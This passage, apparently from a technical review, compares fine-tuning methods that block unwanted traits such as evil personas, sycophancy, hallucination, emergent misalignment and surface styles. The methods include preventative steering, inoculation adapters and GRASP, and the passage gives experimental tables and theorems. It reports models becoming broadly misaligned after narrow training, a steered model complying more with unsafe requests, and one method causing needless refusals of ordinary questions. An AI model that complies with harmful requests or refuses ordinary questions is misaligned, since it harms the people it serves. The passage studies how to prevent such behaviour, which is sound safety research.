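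*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) comes closer to testing surface features. It blocked dictionary entries in one layer of ClinicalBERT while fine-tuning it as a medical classifier. Blocking entries related to artefacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of entries related to mortality made them worse, so the gain depended on which entries were blocked. But a classifier outputs only a label, so this test can't show whether the method keeps a style out of written answers.

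### Supplying the trait during training

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed along with persona vectors, does the opposite of CAFT. The trainer adds the vector v for the unwanted trait to the activations at every token,

h̃ = h + εv,

where ε sets the strength, and leaves the vector out once training ends.

An invented example shows why adding a trait's vector during training can prevent the model from learning the trait. Suppose that the training answers fit best when the activation along v is 5, and the original model produces 1. Ordinary training raises the model's own contribution to 5. If the trainer adds 4, the total is already 5, so training leaves the model's own contribution at 1. If the trainer adds 6, the total is 7, and training lowers the model's own contribution to −1. When the vector is removed, the model then shows less of the trait than it did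 originally.

Grant and colleagues found signs of this overshoot in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On answers written in an evil persona, adding a little of the vector lowered the loss, which was lowest at a strength of 0.75. Above that, the gradient pushed the activations away from the trait. At a strength of 2, the loss was higher than with no vector (3.97 against 3.70 nats), yet the evil score after training was 33 out of 100 instead of 92. Preventative steering therefore can't work only by making the trait less surprising.

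The overshoot can also reduce a habit the model already has. Grant and colleagues took models that had learned pirate speech or capitals and continued training them on the same data. Preventative steering lowered the pirate score from 87.9 to 12.9 and the capitals score from 97.8 to 25.1. Inoculation prompts lowered them only to 80.2 and 96.6. This could matter for a habit such as OLMo 3's heavy use of bold, which the model may have learned before SFT.

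### Pirate speech, Spanish and capitals

Most tests of these methods concern personas, but Grant and colleagues also tested three plain styles. The table shows trait scores out of 100 after training.

| Trait in the training data | No countermeasure | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Capitals | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
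| Evil persona | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |

Both methods blocked the styles almost perfectly and did worse on the rest. But the style datasets consisted of ordinary answers by the same model in the given style, so there was nothing to learn from them except the style. A method that prevented all learning would have scored just as well on them.

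Another of their experiments did require the model to learn one trait and not another. The researchers trained Qwen on its own Spanish answers written in capitals, aiming to keep the Spanish and block the capitals. After preventative steering with a vector for capitals at a strength of 1, the model scored 0.3 for capitals and 95.1 for Spanish, but a strength of 9 blocked both traits. Inoculation prompts against capitals also blocked both, however many prompts the researchers used. In the reverse test, which used a vector for Spanish, the model kept at least half of the capitals only at strengths up to 0.5.

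The right strength was harder to find when the data combined capitals, which the model was meant to keep, with the evil persona:

| Strength | Evil score | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

A strength of 2 removed about two-thirds of the persona but also about two-fifths of the capitals. Higher strengths removed more of the persona and left few capitals. The vector for capitals may work better because letter case is easy to separate from everything else in an answer. A trainer needs to test for the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one, because a low score for the unwanted trait could mean that the strength is too high.

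### What else the vector changes

Some skills are hard to separate from the unwanted trait. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each reworded as 20 short conversations. This training also made the model more likely to make things up. A model can't easily tell a true fact it has never seen from an invented one, so training on new facts can teach it to state things it has low confidence in.

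The model answered about 6 per cent of questions on the new facts correctly before training and 93 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. With enough preventative steering during training to return hallucination to its original level, it answered 79 per cent correctly. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations after training reduced hallucination to the same level but cut accuracy to 37 per cent. Chen and Arditi had more success against hallucination than Grant's team did, perhaps because they steered at every layer instead of one and their training answers were true.

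Chen and Arditi also found that preventative steering left MMLU scores intact. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for changes that MMLU doesn't measure. They trained three models on data full of hallucinations while adding the hallucination vector. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hallucination score was still 77.3 per cent at the strongest setting, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. The vector affected refusals far more than the trait it was meant to block. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength increased.

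That side effect was welcome, and it may partly have restored refusals that the hallucination data had probably weakened. With the sycophancy vector, however, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one benchmark, though its score for harmful answers on another fell from 67 to 61 per cent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller changes may be noise.

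Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared preventative steering with four other defences. Steering was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment in SFT, but it also made the model less able to learn the narrow task in the data. In reinforcement learning, the evil vector could stop the model from learning its task at all. This may be because the model generates its own training answers in reinforcement learning, and a model with an evil persona generates few that earn a reward. The best overall results came from adding ordinary answers to the training data, selected because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did.

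### A removable adapter

An inoculation adapter supplies the unwanted trait through weights instead of a vector. The method has three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait, such as ordinary conversations in capitals.
2. Freeze this adapter and attach it to the model. Train a second adapter on the task data, which contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
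3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

During training, each weight matrix is W + ΔW_trait + ΔW_task, but users get W + ΔW_task. The frozen adapter, ΔW_trait, already produces the capitals, so learning them in ΔW_task would barely reduce the loss. The examples in step 1 can come from a different source than the task data. *Inoculation Adapters* reports six tests in which this worked about as well, on average, as using the same source.

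The method also works for traits that the model can't show on request. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B was trained on French answers written in a cipher, with the aim of teaching it French without the cipher. The cipher moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second letter 8 places and so on, which turns "chat" into "jpjd". An inoculation prompt that explained the cipher failed, because the untrained model couldn't follow it. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably pick up the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word during this training.

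*Inoculation Adapters* compared the method with alternatives on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. Some of the unwanted traits were styles, such as capitals in French answers and poetic prose in answers in which the model states its confidence. Others were sycophancy, hate speech and emergent misalignment. On average, the adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but the model learned less of the wanted trait than with inoculation prompts or preventative steering.

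Two variants add a gate g = σ(Ux + b), where x is the input to a layer, U and b are learned, and σ keeps each value between 0 and 1. In the first, the gate scales the frozen adapter for each token. This variant kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and blocked more of the unwanted trait. The second also multiplies the task adapter by 1 − g, so that one adapter weakens as the other strengthens. It kept about as much of the wanted trait as a naive fine-tune and blocked the unwanted trait about as well as preventative steering.

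CAFT did worse than the adapters on average, but the version tested here took its directions from the frozen adapter, unlike the original procedure. Prompts and preventative steering had an advantage because in four of the nine tests only the best of three versions counted. The uncertainty is too wide to tell how large the adapters' lead is.

In control runs, a frozen adapter with random weights had no effect. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, which suggests the model had partly tied what it learned to the adapter's presence. But users can't restore an adapter by typing, as they can a prompt. In three tests, the plain adapter created no new triggers among prompts that negated or resembled an inoculation prompt. The variant with two gated adapters created some, but they were weaker than those left by inoculation prompts.

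The trainer still needs examples that show the unwanted trait without the intended skill. A short program can produce them for capitals, but not for a habit that nobody has noticed.

### Blocking a feature without a name

A trainer who can't name the feature could discourage every change. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss,

L + λ D_KL,

where D_KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues, this prevented emergent misalignment but also hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. In *Inoculation Adapters*, a penalty on changes to neutral conversations did worst of all the methods. A penalty of this kind has no way to tell a new skill from a new habit.

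GRASP, short for gradient projection of associated spurious patterns, blocks only one part of the change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues start from the fact that any weight change ΔW can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

This is the singular value decomposition. Each pattern measures how much of the direction v is in the matrix's input and adds a matching amount of the direction u to its output. The number σ is the pattern's strength. GRASP treats the strongest pattern as the spurious feature and trains the model again without it:

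1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way and save the final ΔW for every adapted matrix.
2. Compute u₁ and v₁ for each matrix and discard the rest of the fine-tune.
3. Start again from the original model. At every training step, replace the gradient g of each matrix with g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩u₁v₁ᵀ, where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up.

For example, if u₁ and v₁ are both (1, 0), step 3 sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The subtraction adds little computation, but the method needs two training runs instead of one.

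CAFT removes a direction from the activations whether or not the original model used it. GRASP leaves the original weights as they are and only stops training from adding to the pattern. The optimiser could reintroduce some of the pattern, because it rescales gradients before applying them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this in the 196 adapted matrices of a small model, where the pattern's share of the weight change averaged 0.718 after naive training and 0.015 after GRASP.

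### What the theorems guarantee

Whether the strongest pattern is the spurious feature depends on three assumptions about the gradients of individual training examples:

1. The spurious feature always pushes the weights in the same pattern. Its gradient on example i is αᵢu_S v_Sᵀ, where αᵢ is positive and averages ᾱ.
2. The task is complex. Its average gradient μ spreads about evenly over r patterns, or modes, so no single pattern has more than ‖μ‖/√r of it, where ‖μ‖ is the overall size of μ. What remains differs independently from example to example, with a typical size of at most τ.
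3. The spurious feature is surprising, so that ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples.

The causal account behind GRASP, in which the curator's intent produces both the task and the persona, motivates the first and third of these. Under all three, the first theorem states that

|u₁ᵀu_S| · |v₁ᵀv_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N)).

The left side measures how closely the strongest pattern aligns with the spurious one. It is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if either the input or the output directions are perpendicular. The last term is noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

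Suppose ᾱ = 3 and ‖μ‖ = 1, with four task modes and no noise. No pattern can hold more than 1/√4 = 0.5 of the task, so the weight change along the true spurious pattern has a strength of at least 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 per example. The strongest pattern is at least as strong. The task contributes at most 0.5 to it, so the spurious feature contributes at least 2.0. Dividing by the feature's full strength of 3 gives an alignment of at least 0.67.

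According to the second theorem, the subtraction removes nearly all of the spurious gradient and at most a fraction of order 1/√r of the task gradient. If the alignment is c, a fraction 1 − c² of the gradient along the true spurious pattern remains. The table shows the calculation for the invented case.

| Task modes | Alignment, at least | Spurious push left, at most | Average task gradient removed, at most |
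|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 56% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.83 | 31% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 13% | 10% |

These are worst cases, and the real alignment may be much better. But the published proof is slightly too optimistic, because it applies the bound to the total size of the spurious gradient. That total shrinks only to √(1 − c²) of its original size, which is still 36 per cent when c is 0.93. The row for 100 modes also can't apply to the experiments, which used LoRA at ranks 16 and 32, because an update can't contain more patterns than its rank.

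If the spurious feature is no stronger than the task, with ᾱ = ‖μ‖ = 1 and four modes, the bound is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the guarantee covers only surprising features. But the algorithm always subtracts the strongest pattern, so they advise trainers to inspect that pattern first and check for a clear gap between σ₁ and σ₂. If the gap comes after σₖ instead, an extended version of the method removes the first k patterns together.

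The theory also treats ΔW as a sum of gradients with fixed average strengths. In real training, the gradient for a surprising style shrinks once the model has learned the style, while the gradient for a difficult task may persist. A long first run could therefore make the spurious pattern less dominant than the theorem assumes.

### Insecure code

In their first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 6,000 insecure programs. They sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions and counted the misaligned ones, leaving out incoherent answers. The task score is the percentage of the model's programs that were vulnerable on 1,000 held-out prompts, and it was 39.9 before training. The labelled direction in the table is the difference between the average activations on answers a judge rated misaligned and those on answers it rated aligned.

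| Training | Misaligned answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, about two passes through the data | 4.0% | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, one pass | 0.6% | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6 |
| GRASP, two passes | 0.0% | 86.2 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3 |

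With the labelled direction, misalignment returned on the second pass, presumably because the model had learned another way to encode the persona, while with GRASP it stayed at zero. The gap is wider when incoherent answers are included, with 59.1 per cent for the naive model and zero for GRASP.

GRASP's best task score is close to the naive model's, but GRASP took an extra pass through the data to reach it. After two passes each, their scores differ by 7.7 points. A result of zero in 800 answers is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per cent. Even so, no other method in the table did as well on both measures.

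### Medical advice and political posts

The other two experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In the first, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained it on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. They wanted the model to keep the narrow task, giving bad advice on medical questions, without becoming misaligned elsewhere. A judge scored the medical answers from 0 to 5 on how closely they followed the instructions used to generate the training data.

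The two methods compared with GRASP here used the same patterns from the weight change but removed them from the activations. CAFT-time removed them during training, and the other method removed them only when the finished naive model generated answers.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Adherence on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| CAFT-time | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Removal at inference time | 0.3% | 1.18 |
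| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

Removal at inference time gave the lowest misalignment but damaged the model. The model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 under GRASP, and properly engaged with only 33 per cent of the medical ones. CAFT-time had the best adherence, so GRASP was not best on both measures. The counts are also small. If nearly all 800 answers were coherent, 0.5 per cent is about 4 answers and 1.3 per cent is about 10.

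The last experiment used a training set of 3,407 human-written Reddit posts about personal finance, of which 70 per cent leaned to the political right and the rest were neutral. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues then had the models continue 600 prompts on other political subjects, such as healthcare and gun control. Given the opening "The proper role of government in people's lives is", the naive model soon generated the claim that "some legislators are trying to force all Americans into socialism". The table shows how far each model's probability of a right-leaning answer rose above the untrained model's 0.336, and a judge's score from 0 to 5 for the substance of its financial advice.

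| Method | Rightward drift | Financial content |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 1.69 |
| Naive | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| CAFT-time | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Removal at inference time | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP more than halved the drift and had the best content score of the trained models. But the original model gave far better financial advice than any of them, and GRASP undid only about a quarter of the damage from fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning on these posts taught no measurable financial skill, the experiment is a poor test of whether GRASP preserves a skill, though it is a fair test of whether GRASP reduces an unwanted slant.

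### When the strongest pattern is the skill

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite the gap between the first and second patterns as evidence of a dominant persona. On average, σ₁ was 2.3 times σ₂ in the medical model and 2.8 times in the political model. A dominant pattern can also appear without any unwanted persona. In *Spectral Surgery* (2026), the strongest output direction was very similar from layer to layer after Qwen3-8B was trained on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat requests. That direction might represent answer format, instruction-following or something useful.

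*ReGRA* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the strongest pattern can carry the skill. It removed one pattern at a time from finished rank-16 updates and retested the models. Removing the strongest pattern lowered scores by 3.97 points on a programming benchmark and 8.03 points in maths, more than removing any other. GRASP might not cause the same loss, because it retrains the model and lets it learn the skill through other patterns, but a trainer can't assume the strongest pattern is dispensable.

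The risk should be greatest for simple skills. A model that learns to put dates into one fixed format makes nearly the same change on every example, as a persona would. Complicated skills fit the second assumption better. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), full fine-tuning on multi-step travel procedures changed the weights of a 3-billion-parameter model along many directions, with an average effective rank of 888. The 128 strongest directions held only 42.5 per cent of the squared size of that change, so a LoRA update at rank 16 or 32 would have to leave out most of such a skill.

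It is also unclear whether removing one pattern from the gradient is generally enough to block a feature. Grant and colleagues trained on evil answers and deleted the part of the activation gradient along the evil persona vector, at every layer and token. The evil score only fell from 90.0 to 89.6. When they reversed that part of the gradient instead, the score fell to 0.5. Training evidently taught the persona through other directions, much as it did with the labelled direction in the insecure-code experiment. The persona vector and the labelled direction both came from activations, whereas GRASP's patterns come from the weight change that taught the persona, which may be why GRASP did better.

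### From personas to style

Preventative steering blocked pirate speech, Spanish and capitals, which gives some reason to think that GRASP could work on style. It needed only a single vector at one layer for each, so each seems to involve a consistent change in the model, as GRASP's first assumption requires. This does not show that such a style would be the strongest pattern in the weight change. Spanish capitals after an English question might well be, because they are very surprising, but a formal tone that the model already uses would not be.

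Even when a style dominates, GRASP can't tell which styles the trainer wants. In the maths data, every answer calls for both Spanish and capitals, so the weight changes for the two may respond to the same input direction v. Their sum is then

a u_Spanish vᵀ + b u_capitals vᵀ = (a u_Spanish + b u_capitals)vᵀ,

where a and b are their strengths. This is a single pattern, and GRASP would remove both styles at once. That suits a trainer who wants neither. A trainer who is building a maths tutor for schools in Mexico would lose the Spanish too, and would do better with a method that names the capitals.

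Triggers learned from large mixed datasets are harder to block. Tülu 3 learned from one of its many data sources to write code in reply to formal words, so the habit probably accounts for a small part of the total weight change. The strongest pattern more likely reflects something that all the sources share, such as answering as an assistant. A trainer could run GRASP on each source separately, but would then have to decide whether each source's strongest pattern was a quirk or the reason the source was included.

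The Reddit experiment came close to testing style. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that GRASP improved the financial content partly because the model relied less on the casual tone of the posts. Their judge scored every answer for both tone and content, but they published only the content scores.
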